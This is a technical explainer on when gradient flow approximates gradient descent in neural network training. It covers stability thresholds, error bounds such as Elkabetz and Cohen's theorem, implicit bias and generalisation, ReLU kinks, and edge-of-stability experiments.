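# When gradient flow approximates gradient descent, and where it misleads about generalisation

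## Gradient descent, gradient flow and the step size

Gradient descent is the basic procedure for training neural networks. It starts from initial parameters, works out which small change would reduce the error on the training examples fastest, moves the parameters a short distance in that direction, and repeats. Gradient flow is an idealised version in which the steps are infinitely small, so the parameters follow a smooth curve. Much of the mathematical theory of how networks learn concerns gradient flow, but real training moves in discrete steps. Whether a result about the flow also holds for real training depends largely on the step size, but also on whether the result concerns the path that training takes or how well the trained network does on new data.

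The parameters of a network, which can number in the billions, form one long vector θ. The training loss L(θ) is the average, over the training examples, of a penalty for the gap between the network's output and the correct answer. For a numerical prediction the penalty is often the squared difference. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of partial derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent subtracts a multiple of it:

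θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η∇L(θ(k))

The positive number η is the step size, also called the learning rate. Each update moves the parameters a distance of η times the length of the gradient, so the same step size gives long moves where the loss is steep and short ones where it is nearly level.

In this plain form, each update uses the whole training set. Practitioners almost always estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples instead, and they often modify the update rule as well. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) nonetheless describes the plain algorithm as the conceptual basis of the popular ones. Studying it also separates the effect of the step size from the effect of random sampling.

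### The flow as a limit of small steps

Move θ(k) to the left-hand side of the update and divide by η:

[θ(k+1) − θ(k)] / η = −∇L(θ(k))

Now let each update take up an amount η of a notional time t, so that step k falls at t = kη. The left-hand side is then a change of position divided by the time it took. As η shrinks, it becomes a derivative, and the result is gradient flow:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

Any fair comparison of gradient descent with gradient flow matches them at equal times kη, so the number of steps k has to grow as the step size η falls. A hundred steps of size 0.01 and ten thousand steps of size 0.0001 both cover one unit of time.

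Many differential equations have no closed-form solution, and the simplest way to approximate one is Euler's method, which computes the velocity at the current point, moves in a straight line at that velocity for a time η, then computes the velocity again. Applying Euler's method to gradient flow gives exactly gradient descent with step size η. Elkabetz and Cohen (2021), in *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, use this equivalence to apply results from numerical analysis to the theory of training.

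Each straight segment misses the bend in the true curve. If both processes start at the same θ, a Taylor expansion puts the flow after time η at

θ − η∇L + ½η²H∇L + …

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Gradient descent keeps only the first two terms, so a single step errs by roughly ½η²H∇L. A run that covers a fixed time T needs T/η steps, and errors of order η² accumulate to a total of order η. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) relies on this fact to test its formulas for the flow: its simulations of the flow are gradient descent with small steps. The phrase "order η" conceals a constant, however, which can grow exponentially with training time in the worst case.

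Theorists prefer the flow because calculus applies to it directly. The chain rule gives the rate at which the loss changes:

dL/dt = ∇L · dθ/dt = −‖∇L‖² ≤ 0

So the loss never rises along the flow, whatever its shape, provided only that it is differentiable. Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025), in *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, a tutorial at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, show how much more follows in a few lines. Suppose that the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped in the sense that a straight line between two points of its graph never dips below the graph. For any reference point ν, half the squared distance from θ to ν then changes at a rate of at most L(ν) − L(θ). Integrating from time 0 to t, and using the fact that the loss never rises, gives

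L(θ(t)) − L(ν) ≤ ‖θ(0) − ν‖² / 2t

The price of this convenience is that the flow leaves out the number of steps, and with it the computational cost of training.

### Curvature and the descent lemma

Guaranteeing that gradient descent lowers the loss requires a condition on the loss's curvature, which the Hessian measures. The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the second derivative of the loss along its eigenvector. An eigenvalue is large and positive where the loss curves steeply upwards, near zero where it is flat, and negative where it curves downwards. The sharpness, as Cohen and colleagues define it, is the largest eigenvalue. They explicitly make no connection between sharpness and performance on new data. Other authors have used the word for other quantities, often ones they do connect with that performance.

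Suppose that no eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds S anywhere on the straight segment from θ to the next iterate. Taylor's theorem then gives, for some point ν on that segment,

L(θ − η∇L) = L(θ) − η‖∇L‖² + ½η² ∇Lᵀ H(ν) ∇L ≤ L(θ) − η‖∇L‖² (1 − ηS/2)

If η is less than 2/S, the last bracket is positive, and the step lowers the loss unless the gradient is already zero. This result is called the descent lemma. The term −η‖∇L‖² is the rate at which gradient flow changes the loss, multiplied by the elapsed time η. The η² term arises because the gradient changes during the step, while the update uses only its starting value. For a fixed step size, the condition requires the curvature S to be less than 2/η, which is called the stability threshold. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so above the threshold the loss may rise or fall, depending on the direction of the gradient.

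### A quadratic loss at three step sizes

A loss with a single parameter shows the difference exactly. Let L(θ) = ½λθ², which has its minimum at θ = 0 and sharpness λ everywhere. The gradient is λθ, so each step of gradient descent multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. The flow has the solution θ(t) = θ(0)e^(−λt), and over the same time η it multiplies θ by e^(−ηλ). With λ = 10 the descent lemma requires a step size below 0.2. Starting from θ = 1:

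| Step size η | Gradient descent, factor per step | Gradient flow, factor over the same time | Gradient descent after 10 steps | Gradient flow after the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.349 | 0.368 |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | 0.22 | 0.001 | 0.0000003 |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | 0.12 | 2.59 | 0.0000000008 |

At η = 0.01, gradient descent and gradient flow are nearly identical after one step and differ by about 5 per cent after ten. At η = 0.15, each step of gradient descent crosses the minimum and lands half as far away on the other side, while the flow approaches from one side and never crosses. Both still converge to zero, and the loss under gradient descent falls to a quarter of its value with every step. At η = 0.21, each step of gradient descent lands 10 per cent farther from the minimum than the last, so the loss grows by 21 per cent per step without limit. After the same number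 of steps, the flow is closer to the minimum than at either smaller step size, because larger steps correspond to more elapsed time.

The flow's factor e^(−ηλ) lies between 0 and 1 for all positive λ and η, so the flow has no stability threshold, while gradient descent has one at λ = 2/η. For general losses too, *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that every strict local minimum is stable under the flow, whereas gradient descent can settle stably only in minima whose sharpness is below 2/η. The step size therefore limits which solutions gradient descent can reach.

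With many parameters, a quadratic loss splits into separate one-parameter problems, one for each eigenvector of the Hessian. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with eigenvalues of 20 and 1, for which the threshold on the step size is 0.1. At η = 0.09 gradient descent converges in both directions. Each step multiplies the flat coordinate (eigenvalue 1) by 0.91, compared with 0.914 for the flow. The steep coordinate (eigenvalue 20) flips sign and shrinks by a factor of 0.8, compared with 0.165 for the flow. At η = 0.11 the steep coordinate grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and the whole run diverges, although the flat coordinate still converges at nearly the same rate as the flow. A few steep directions can therefore make the flow a poor approximation to gradient descent even when it is accurate in all the others.

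The loss of a neural network is not quadratic, but a quadratic approximates it near any point, and the threshold 2/η still matters. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) report that gradient descent on networks stays close to the flow while the sharpness is below 2/η and departs from it when the sharpness reaches 2/η. Gradient descent then usually oscillates without diverging, in a regime known as the edge of stability.

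### Test error, interpolation and implicit bias

A low training loss shows that a network fits its training examples, but users care about generalisation, the network's performance on data it did not train on. Researchers measure generalisation on held-out examples, either as test loss, which uses the same loss function as training, or as test error, the share of wrong answers.

Modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than training examples, so fitting the training data seldom determines the test error. Each example imposes roughly one equation on the parameters, and a system with fewer equations than unknowns usually has infinitely many solutions. Take a predictor w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and a single training example with input (2, 1) and correct answer 5. Every pair of weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fits it exactly, including (2, 1), (0, 5) and (2.5, 0). For a new input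 (0, 1), these three predict 1, 5 and 0. Solutions that fit the training data exactly are called interpolating solutions, and neural networks also have many of them. In the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, Vardi (2022) observes that most solutions that fit the training data well generalise badly, but those that training reaches in practice often generalise well.

The choice among them must therefore depend on something other than the loss, and partly on the training algorithm. In the two-weight example, the gradient is always a multiple of the input (2, 1), so a run that starts from zero weights can move only along the line through (2, 1). It ends at the weights (2, 1), the exact fit nearest to its starting point. This holds for gradient flow and for gradient descent with any step size small enough to converge. Vardi describes the general result that, in linear regression,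 gradient flow converges to the global minimum closest to the initial weights, and this extends to gradient descent.

Such a tendency is called an implicit bias. It is usually contrasted with explicit regularisation, in which the designer adds a term to the loss, such as a penalty on large weights, to discourage overfitting. *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (2020) describes implicit regularisation as the choice of certain structured solutions, as if the loss included such a term. According to *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026), most theory treats implicit regularisation as a bias towards simpler functions.

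Many authors use "implicit bias" and "implicit regularisation" interchangeably, but the distinction matters for test error. An implicit bias determines which solution training reaches, and whether that solution generalises well depends on the data. In the two-weight example, if the true rule is 2x₁ + x₂, the bias towards the nearest solution leads training to exactly that rule. If the true rule is 2.5x₁, the same bias leads to a model that predicts 1 for the input (0, 1), where the right answer is 0. A bias towards solutions with few non-zero weights would have done better.

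Large networks show the same dependence. In *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, Varma and Hassibi (2025) recount an experiment on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The experiment used mirror descent, a family of algorithms related to gradient descent, each of which tends towards the interpolating solution that minimises a chosen function of the weights. The version that minimises the ℓ10 norm, a measure dominated by the largest weights, did better on test images than stochastic gradient descent, the minibatch form of gradient descent, while the version that favours sparse weights did worse. In Varma and Hassibi's own theorems, which cover linear regression with Gaussian data, the best bias depends on the noise in the labels, the spread of the data and the distribution of the true parameters.

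Large step sizes can bias training towards solutions that generalise worse. In *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, Kamber and Parhi (2026) trained a linear recurrent network, which reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a fixed-size summary forward. They gave it enough capacity that all of its loss-minimising solutions make the same predictions on sequences up to the training length and can differ only on longer ones. With step sizes large enough to reach the edge of stability, the network converged to relatively flat minima and predicted longer sequences worse than it did when trained with smaller steps. Among the runs at the edge of stability, larger steps made these predictions worse still. The model is small and the test is specialised, so the result does not show that large steps usually hurt, but it does show that a bias towards flat minima does not always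 improve generalisation. Kamber and Parhi therefore do not call an implicit bias a regulariser until the solutions it favours have been compared with the others.

### Three senses of a good approximation

The claim that gradient flow approximates gradient descent well can mean different things. The strictest meaning is agreement of path, where the distance between θ(k) and the flow's position at time kη stays small at every step up to some stated time. A looser meaning is agreement of endpoint, where the two may take different paths but reach solutions that share some property, such as norm, sharpness or test error. The property has to be named, since two solutions can have equal norms and unequal test errors. An even looser meaning is agreement of conclusion, where a qualitative theorem about the flow also holds for gradient descent, even if the individual numbers differ.

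On the quadratic at η = 0.15, gradient descent reaches the same endpoint as gradient flow but takes a different path. Logistic regression, a standard method for sorting data into two classes, has no endpoint when a flat boundary can separate the classes perfectly, because the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. Under gradient flow, the direction of the weights still converges to the one that gives the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, and Vardi notes that this also holds for gradient descent. The theorem that the loss never rises under gradient flow does not carry over to gradient descent once the step size is too large for the descent lemma.

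Gradient descent can track gradient flow closely until the sharpness reaches 2/η and then depart from it, so agreement over part of a run does not guarantee agreement over the rest. Test error depends only on the function that the final parameters compute, and two runs can follow distant paths to functions that are equally accurate on new data. A measured gap between the paths is therefore not enough to show a gap in test error, nor do equal test errors show that the paths were close.

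## Theorems on how closely gradient descent follows gradient flow

Gradient descent is Euler's method applied to gradient flow, so theorems about the error of Euler's method also apply to training. Given a time t and a tolerance ε, they guarantee a step size η at which every iterate θ(k) up to time t lies within ε of φ(kη), the flow's position at time kη. How small η must be depends mostly on whether the loss curves downwards along the path.

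### From one step's error to the error of a whole run

If gradient descent and gradient flow start a step at the same point, they end it roughly ½η²H∇L apart. This gap is at most ½βGη² if no eigenvalue of the Hessian H exceeds β in absolute value and the gradient norm never exceeds G. *Shadowing Properties of Optimization Algorithms* (Orvieto and Lucchi, 2019) derives this bound and notes that it cannot be improved in general.

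After that first step, the two processes are at different points, and the curvature between them determines whether the gap grows or shrinks. The gradients at two points separated by a small displacement e differ by about He, where H is the Hessian, so one step of gradient descent turns e into about (I − ηH)e. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, the step multiplies the gap by 1 − ηλ. Small steps therefore shrink the gap where the loss curves upwards. Where it curves downwards, with λ = −m, each step multiplies the gap by 1 + ηm, which compounds to about exp(mt) over t/η steps.

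On the loss −½θ², which is shaped like the top of a ridge, gradient flow started at θ = 0.0001 reaches 2.203 by time 10. Gradient descent from the same point with a step size of 0.01 takes a thousand steps to cover the same time and reaches 2.096. The error in its first step is only five billionths, but it grows about 22,000-fold by time 10 because of the ridge's curvature. Later steps make larger errors that have less time to grow, so each of the thousand steps contributes about equally to the final gap of 0.107.

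### Elkabetz and Cohen's bound

Elkabetz and Cohen add up these contributions with a standard theorem from numerical analysis. They draw a tube of radius ε around the flow's path up to time t and let β and G bound the curvature and the gradient inside it. They also choose a function m(s) such that no Hessian eigenvalue within ε of φ(s) is lower than −m(s). If both processes start at the same point, their Theorem 3 guarantees that gradient descent stays in the tube, within ε of the flow at matching times, provided that for every s up to t

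η < ε / (βG · I(s)), where I(s) = ∫₀ˢ exp(∫ᵣˢ m(u) du) dr

Gradient descent keeps the same velocity between updates. It travels at most ηG in that time, so new error enters at a rate of at most βGη, the bound on the difference between its velocity and the negative gradient at its current position. The exponential is the factor by which an error made at time r has grown by time s, and the outer integral adds up the errors made at all earlier times. If the two processes start at different points, the theorem first subtracts the initial gap, magnified to account for its growth, from the tolerance ε.

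Doubling either β or G halves the permitted step. The lowest curvature appears in an exponent, so its effect can be far greater. Describing the error as "order η" leaves out the worst-case growth that this exponent causes.

A coarser version, Corollary 4, replaces m(s) with a single number m, where −m is the lowest eigenvalue that the Hessian takes anywhere. It assumes that the loss is non-negative and that β bounds the curvature everywhere. The permitted step size then falls into three cases:

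- For a strongly convex loss, whose Hessian eigenvalues all exceed some positive number, m is negative and η < cε|m|.
- For a loss that is convex but not strongly so, m = 0 and η < cε/t.
- For a non-convex loss, m is positive and η < cεm/(e^(mt) − 1).

The constant c is 1/(√(2β³L(θ(0))) + β²ε) in all three. With |m| = 1, the limits are as follows, in units of cε:

| Training time t | Strongly convex | Convex | Non-convex | Convex limit divided by non-convex limit |
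|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.000045 | 2,200 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.000000002 | 24 million |

At t = 10, the step-size limit is cε/10 if the loss is convex and cε/22,025 if it is not. Reaching t = 10 therefore needs about 100/(cε) steps in the convex case and about 220,000/(cε) in the non-convex case.

In the strongly convex case, the bound on the gap does not depend on time because each step shrinks the existing gap as well as adding new error. Orvieto and Lucchi argue that if every eigenvalue is at least μ and η is at most 1/β, a step reduces the existing gap E by at least ημE and adds at most ½βGη². The gap therefore cannot exceed the value at which these balance, E = βGη/(2μ), however long training lasts. For the one-parameter quadratic with λ = 10, started at θ = 1 with a step size of 0.01, the bound is 0.05 and the true gap peaks at about 0.019.

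In the convex case, the error from each step neither shrinks nor grows afterwards, so the total error grows in proportion to time. Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, prove a bound of this kind for a classifier with K classes, some much rarer than others. If β again bounds the curvature and η is at most 1/β, the gap at time t is at most ½βηt. The flow learns the classes one after another, from most to least common, and a class that makes up a fraction π of the data takes a time of about (log K)/π. Keeping the bound small until the rarest classes are learned therefore requires a correspondingly small step.

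Elkabetz and Cohen also prove that the exponential in the non-convex case is sometimes unavoidable. On the ridge, gradient descent reaches the flow's position about 0.05 units of time late, but in their counterexample no change of timing removes the gap. The loss first curves downwards twice as strongly in one direction as in another. Finite steps slow the motion more in the more strongly curved direction, so gradient descent leaves this region displaced from the flow's path by an amount proportional to η. It then enters a region where the curvature is −a in both directions, and the displacement grows like e^(at). In a third direction the loss curves upwards so strongly that steps above 1/(6a) diverge, which rules out using large steps to avoid the problem.

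For suitable starting points and times, no iterate then comes within ε of φ(t) if η is at least (10¹⁴/a)e^(−at)ε. The factor 10¹⁴ is so large that, with a = 1 and ε = 0.1, t must reach about 32 before the result excludes any step size that the third direction permits. The example therefore shows how the worst case depends on time, but it gives little information about the step-size limit in a run of ordinary length.

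### Negative curvature and high curvature

The factor 1 − ηλ can exceed 1 in absolute value in two ways, and they have different remedies.

If λ is negative, the factor exceeds 1 at every step size. The flow also drives neighbouring points apart, so this growth is a property of the loss, and smaller steps reduce the errors but don't stop the loss from magnifying them. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) compares two exact flows, with no discretisation, on datasets of n examples that differ in a single example. Swapping the example changes the velocity by at most 2G/n, and the gap between the flows after time t is at most 2G/(μn) for a strongly convex loss, 2Gt/n for a convex one and 2G(e^(βt) − 1)/(βn) for a non-convex one. Elkabetz and Cohen's corollary covers the same three cases for the error of a finite step instead of a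 change in the data.

If λ is greater than 2/η, the factor is below −1, and the error oscillates and grows even though the flow draws neighbouring points together. This growth comes from the step size and stops once η falls below 2/λ. Cohen and colleagues give the critical step size as 2/λmax, where λmax is the greatest sharpness along the flow's path. In many of their networks, though not all, gradient descent with a step size below this value tracked the flow for the whole of training.

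Growth caused by negative curvature and oscillation caused by too large a step can each occur without the other. The ridge has no positive curvature, and the quadratic with eigenvalues 20 and 1, which diverges at a step size of 0.11, has no negative curvature. Corollary 4 describes only the growth, because its conditions rule out steps large enough to cause oscillation. Its constant c is less than 1/(β²ε), so in any run of at least one step, the step size must be below 1/β, which is half the stability threshold at the greatest curvature anywhere.

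The distinction affects Elkabetz and Cohen's suggestion about weight decay, a penalty on large weights that sometimes helps networks fit their training data. The penalty adds a constant to every Hessian eigenvalue, which raises the lowest curvature and so may bring gradient descent closer to the flow. If it raises the lowest eigenvalue from −1 to −0.9, the non-convex limit at t = 10 becomes about 2.4 times larger, with c held fixed. But it also raises the sharpness by 0.1, which moves training slightly closer to the stability threshold.

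### Why the path through a deep network can be gentler

The bound would be useless for deep networks if it had to assume the lowest curvature found anywhere, because that curvature has no lower limit. For example, a network of three layers with one weight each, u, v and w, can have the loss ½(uvw − 1)². At u = v = 0 and w = 100, the lowest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian is −100, and a larger w makes it lower still. Elkabetz and Cohen prove that the curvature is unbounded below in general for networks of three or more layers with homogeneous activations, meaning that scaling the input by a positive number scales the output by the same number. Linear activations and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(z, 0), are both homogeneous.

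Extreme points like this one have very unequal layers, and a flow that starts near zero does not reach them. If the three weights start equal, at a small value s, they stay equal while s rises to 1, where the loss is zero. The lowest eigenvalue starts just below zero, falls to −0.70 when s is 0.46, returns to zero when s is 0.74 and is not negative after that. From s = 0.1, the flow takes about nine units of time to pass through the region of negative curvature, which magnifies an error about 33 times. A constant curvature of −0.70 over the same period would magnify it about 500 times, but the actual curvature is weaker for most of that period.

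For linear networks with full weight matrices W₁ to Wₙ, the equal layers of the example become a conservation law. Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, give a short proof. The chain rule makes the gradients of neighbouring layers share most of their factors, and it follows that

Wⱼ₊₁ᵀ (dWⱼ₊₁/dt) = (dWⱼ/dt) Wⱼᵀ

Adding this equation to its transpose and integrating shows that Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ − WⱼWⱼᵀ never changes under the flow. If the weights start near zero, this difference stays tiny, so the layers stay balanced. Each layer then has a norm of about ‖W‖^(1/n), where W is the product of all n layers.

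Elkabetz and Cohen insert this into a formula for the Hessian. The Hessian has a part that is never negative, because the loss is convex in W, and a part proportional to the gradient with respect to W. For layers that are exactly balanced, the lowest eigenvalue is no lower than

−(n − 1) √d ‖∇_W L‖ ‖W‖^(1−2/n)

where d is the smaller of the input and output dimensions. In a network of at least three layers this bound is close to zero at the start, because W is small, and close to zero at the end, because the gradient vanishes at a minimum. Elkabetz and Cohen call such paths "roughly convex". They prove a similar bound for ReLU and convolutional networks, with a term that depends on the smallest layer, though it holds only where the loss is differentiable.

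"Roughly convex" describes the lowest curvature at each point of the path, but the theorem depends on the integral of that curvature over the whole path, so slightly negative curvature that lasts a long time can do as much damage as strongly negative curvature that passes quickly. Elkabetz and Cohen control the integral only for a deep linear network with a single output, squared loss and whitened inputs (transformed to be uncorrelated and of equal variance). They also assume that the layers start exactly balanced, and that W starts small and does not point directly away from its target.

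They first prove that the flow comes close to the lowest possible loss by a time T they can calculate. They then bound the integral of m. The bound does not depend on time and grows only with the logarithm of 1/‖W(0)‖, apart from a term they can make small by narrowing the tube. The error therefore grows by at most a power of 1/‖W(0)‖, rather than exponentially in t. Finally, Theorem 3 gives a step size that keeps gradient descent inside the tube until T. Points close enough to the flow at T also have nearly minimal loss, so gradient descent converges as well. If the balanced weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution and the network has more than one input, the guarantee holds with probability one.

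The method applies to more than the final loss. Test loss is also a smooth function of such a network's parameters, so a gradient descent run that stays close enough to the flow has nearly the same test loss as the flow at every matching time.

The weakness of the guarantee is that it requires extremely small steps. For a three-layer network whose W starts with length 0.2, at right angles to its target, Elkabetz and Cohen's formula requires a step size of about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ and about 2 × 10²⁶ steps to reach a loss within 0.01 of the minimum. The number of steps also grows exponentially with depth. They cite a proof by Ohad Shamir that this exponential growth is unavoidable in networks one unit wide, and they leave open whether it is unavoidable in the networks they study. In their experiments, gradient descent stayed close to the flow at a step size of 0.001, many orders of magnitude larger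 than the guarantee allows.

Part of that excess comes from the proof technique. Cohen and Razin explain that a result about gradient flow can be extended to gradient descent either by bounding the distance between the two or by redoing the analysis directly for discrete steps. Elkabetz and Cohen compare their result with an earlier one by Arora and colleagues, which analyses discrete steps directly. The earlier result covers networks with several outputs and needs a number of steps that grows only polynomially with depth. However, it requires a start sufficiently close to the global minimum, while Elkabetz and Cohen's result allows a random start near zero.

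### Sharper and looser versions of the bound

Diagonal linear networks show how much the constants can matter. They are linear predictors in which each weight is a difference of powers, θ₊ᵖ − θ₋ᵖ, with p at least 2. When all the parameters start at the same tiny value α, the flow converges close to the interpolating solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which favours sparse solutions. Wind, Antun and Hansen (2023), in *Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation in optimization*, prove that gradient descent stays within ε of the flow up to time t if

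η ≤ min{ε, α/p} · e^(−C₂t) / C₁

Let N be the number of input features, A the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, y the vector of answers and σ the smallest singular value of A. With M = 2√N‖y‖/σ + αᵖ, the constants are

C₁ = 40p√N ‖A‖² M^(2−1/p) and C₂ = 50p²√N ‖A‖² M^(2−2/p)

For a single training example with input (1, 0.5) and answer 1, with p = 2 and α = 0.1, C₂ is about 898. The permitted step size at t = 1 is then below 10⁻³⁹⁰, which is too small to represent in double-precision arithmetic.

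The bound is this loose because C₂ limits the absolute size of the Hessian, so positive curvature, which shrinks errors, is treated as if it magnified them. Elkabetz and Cohen's Theorem 3 would count only negative curvature. Wind and colleagues wanted an explicit procedure for computing the flow's solution to any accuracy, as a step in proving that no single set of constants can bound the flow's distance from the sparse solution for every dataset. The looseness does no harm there, because any computable positive step size is enough, but the condition is useless as advice about training.

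Miyagawa (2022), in *Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks*, aims for an equality instead of a bound. After k steps from a common start, the gap φ(kη) − θ(k) equals the sum of ½η²H∇L over the points the flow has passed, plus terms of order η³. On the ridge, this sum predicts a gap of 0.011, but the true gap is 0.107. The formula assumes that k stays fixed as η shrinks, so the elapsed time kη shrinks too, and earlier errors have no time to grow. Over a fixed time, the omitted growth of earlier errors is as large as the new errors the formula includes. Miyagawa's step-size condition, η < √(2ε/(kR)), where R is the greatest length of H∇L along the path, has the same limitation. Substituting k = t/η gives η < 2ε/(tR), so the limit on η shrinks as 1/t, as in the convex case, whatever the sign of the curvature. The condition is a good guide for short runs and for paths with little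 negative curvature.

Orvieto and Lucchi relax a different requirement, that both processes start at the same point. They ask whether gradient descent started from some nearby point stays close to the flow, a property called shadowing. On the ridge, if gradient descent starts at 0.000105 instead of 0.0001, it meets the flow at time 10, and the gap along the way never exceeds about 0.004. Orvieto and Lucchi prove shadowing for strongly convex losses and near saddle points where no Hessian eigenvalue is zero. In the directions that curve downwards, they find the starting point by running gradient descent backwards from the flow's endpoint.

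Shadowing helps explain what training typically does from a random start, since a tiny shift in the start rarely matters. It does not predict an individual run, because the right shift depends on where the flow goes later. The eigenvalue condition also excludes the minima of most overparameterised networks, because the loss is flat along their families of interpolating solutions.

### Networks whose loss has kinks

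All of these bounds assume that the gradient changes smoothly, which it does not in a ReLU network. The slope of max(z, 0) jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, so a tiny change in the weights that switches a unit on for some training example can change the gradient by a fixed amount. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) proves that this rules out any global bound β on how fast the gradient changes. Without β, the limits above on the error of a single step and on its later growth no longer apply.

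Theorists define the flow at a kink using the Clarke subdifferential, the set of all averages of the gradients found arbitrarily close to the point. For the loss |θ| at θ = 0, this set is the interval from −1 to 1. It contains zero, so the flow can stop there. Gradient descent with step size 0.1, started at 0.25, ends up alternating between 0.05 and −0.05. This kink is harmless because the gap between gradient descent and the flow never exceeds the step size. A kink that points upwards, like the peak of −|θ|, is worse because several flows can leave the same point, so the distance to the flow is not uniquely defined.

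Elkabetz and Cohen analyse ReLU networks by dividing almost all of parameter space into regions in which each unit is either on or off for each training example. Inside a region the loss is smooth, and Theorem 3 applies until the path reaches the boundary. They knew of no version of the underlying theorem for Clarke flows. Gradient flow and gradient descent cross a boundary at slightly different times. If the flow approaches at speed v and the gradient jumps by J, a gap of e makes the crossing times differ by up to about e/v, during which the two velocities differ by J. The crossing can therefore add about eJ/v to the gap. A single fast crossing adds little, but a network with many units and many examples can cross many boundaries, and when a path grazes one, v is close to zero and the added gap can be large.

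The recent paper *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* proposes working around this gap by replacing the Hessian condition with bounds on the generalised derivatives of the update itself in the region that training visits. If those bounds show that each update brings nearby points closer together, small perturbations die out, as in the strongly convex case. This condition cannot be expected to hold everywhere, particularly where training crosses boundaries, and would have to be verified for each path.

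Another approach is to prove a result separately for the flow and for gradient descent. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) does this for a single ReLU neuron trained to add numbers modulo p. It proves its counterexample for Clarke flows from an open set of starting points, and separately for gradient descent on the full training set with a fixed step size, taking the slope of the ReLU at zero to be 0. The theorem for gradient descent does not by itself extend to minibatches, momentum or Adam, which adapts the step for each parameter.

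## Experiments that compare the two training paths

Elkabetz and Cohen's theorem guarantees that gradient descent stays near the flow only at step sizes far smaller than those used in practice, so experiments are needed to test whether it does at ordinary step sizes. These experiments start two runs from the same initial weights, one at the step size of interest and one that approximates the flow, and compare them at equal times kη.

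Elkabetz and Cohen approximated gradient flow by running gradient descent with smaller steps. They trained three-layer networks, with either linear or ReLU activations, to classify MNIST handwritten digits. The main run had a step size of 0.001, and the others took steps 2, 5, 10 and 20 times smaller. Each iterate of the main run therefore corresponded to a later iterate of every other run. For example, iterate k corresponded to iterate 20k of the run with the smallest steps. The training losses barely differed, and the runs stayed much closer to one another than to their common starting point. Convolutional networks gave similar results.

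Using small steps in place of the exact flow adds little error here. If the error is proportional to η, the run with steps 20 times smaller has a twentieth of the main run's error, so the distance between the two runs is about 95 per cent of the main run's distance from the flow. The narrow range of step sizes is a more serious limitation. At η = 0.001 the stability threshold 2/η is 2,000, which a small network on an easy task may never reach. The runs show agreement at one conventional step size, but not how large the step can be before agreement ends.

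### Integrating the flow separately

Cohen and colleagues looked for that point by computing the flow with the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method. Each step combines gradients from four points instead of the one used by Euler's method, which reduces the error of a step of length h from order h² to order h⁵. They set h to 1/λ or 0.5/λ, where λ was the most recently measured sharpness. On a quadratic with curvature λ, the flow multiplies the distance to the minimum by 0.368 over a time 1/λ. A Runge–Kutta step of that length multiplies it by 0.375, and an Euler step multiplies it by 0.

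Their main experiments used the first 5,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and eleven small networks, some fully connected and some convolutional, with several activation functions. They trained each network with both squared-error loss and cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. They chose step sizes for which 2/η was evenly spaced between the sharpness at the start and the greatest sharpness on the flow's path, so that each run would meet its threshold at a different point. To save disk space, they stored random low-dimensional projections of the weights, which roughly preserve relative distances, and measured the gap between the projections.

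In every network built from smooth components, the distance between gradient descent and the flow stayed close to zero until the sharpness reached 2/η, then began to grow. Runs with larger steps reached their thresholds earlier and left the flow earlier. When Cohen and colleagues plotted sharpness against time kη, the curves for different step sizes coincided until each reached its own threshold. The ordinary error of Euler's method was present throughout but was small compared with the separation caused by instability.

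### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

The sharpness reaches 2/η because it tends to rise during training, which Cohen and colleagues call progressive sharpening. In a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units (tanh is a smooth S-shaped activation), trained with squared error at η = 2/600, the sharpness dipped briefly and then rose until the network classified 99 per cent of the training images correctly, but it never reached the threshold of 2/η = 600.

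They then trained the same network at η = 0.01, where the threshold is 200. When the sharpness crossed 200, the weights began to oscillate along the Hessian's leading eigenvector, the direction of greatest curvature. The loss kept falling smoothly at first and spiked only about 215 steps later. The quadratic model predicts this kind of delay. At a sharpness of 202, for example, each step multiplies the oscillation by −1.02, so a tiny oscillation takes about 35 steps to double.

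The quadratic model also predicts that the oscillation will grow without limit, but this did not happen. After the spike, the loss began falling again, with frequent short rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. To test how far the quadratic model holds, they paused training at several points and continued from each on both the real loss and its quadratic approximation. Before the edge, the two runs nearly coincided. At the edge, the run on the quadratic quickly diverged, while the run on the real loss kept making progress. The next section covers the higher-order terms that prevent divergence.

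Cutting the step size partway through a run shows that the threshold had been holding the sharpness down. Cohen and colleagues trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness settled near 200, then reduced the step size to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near 300.

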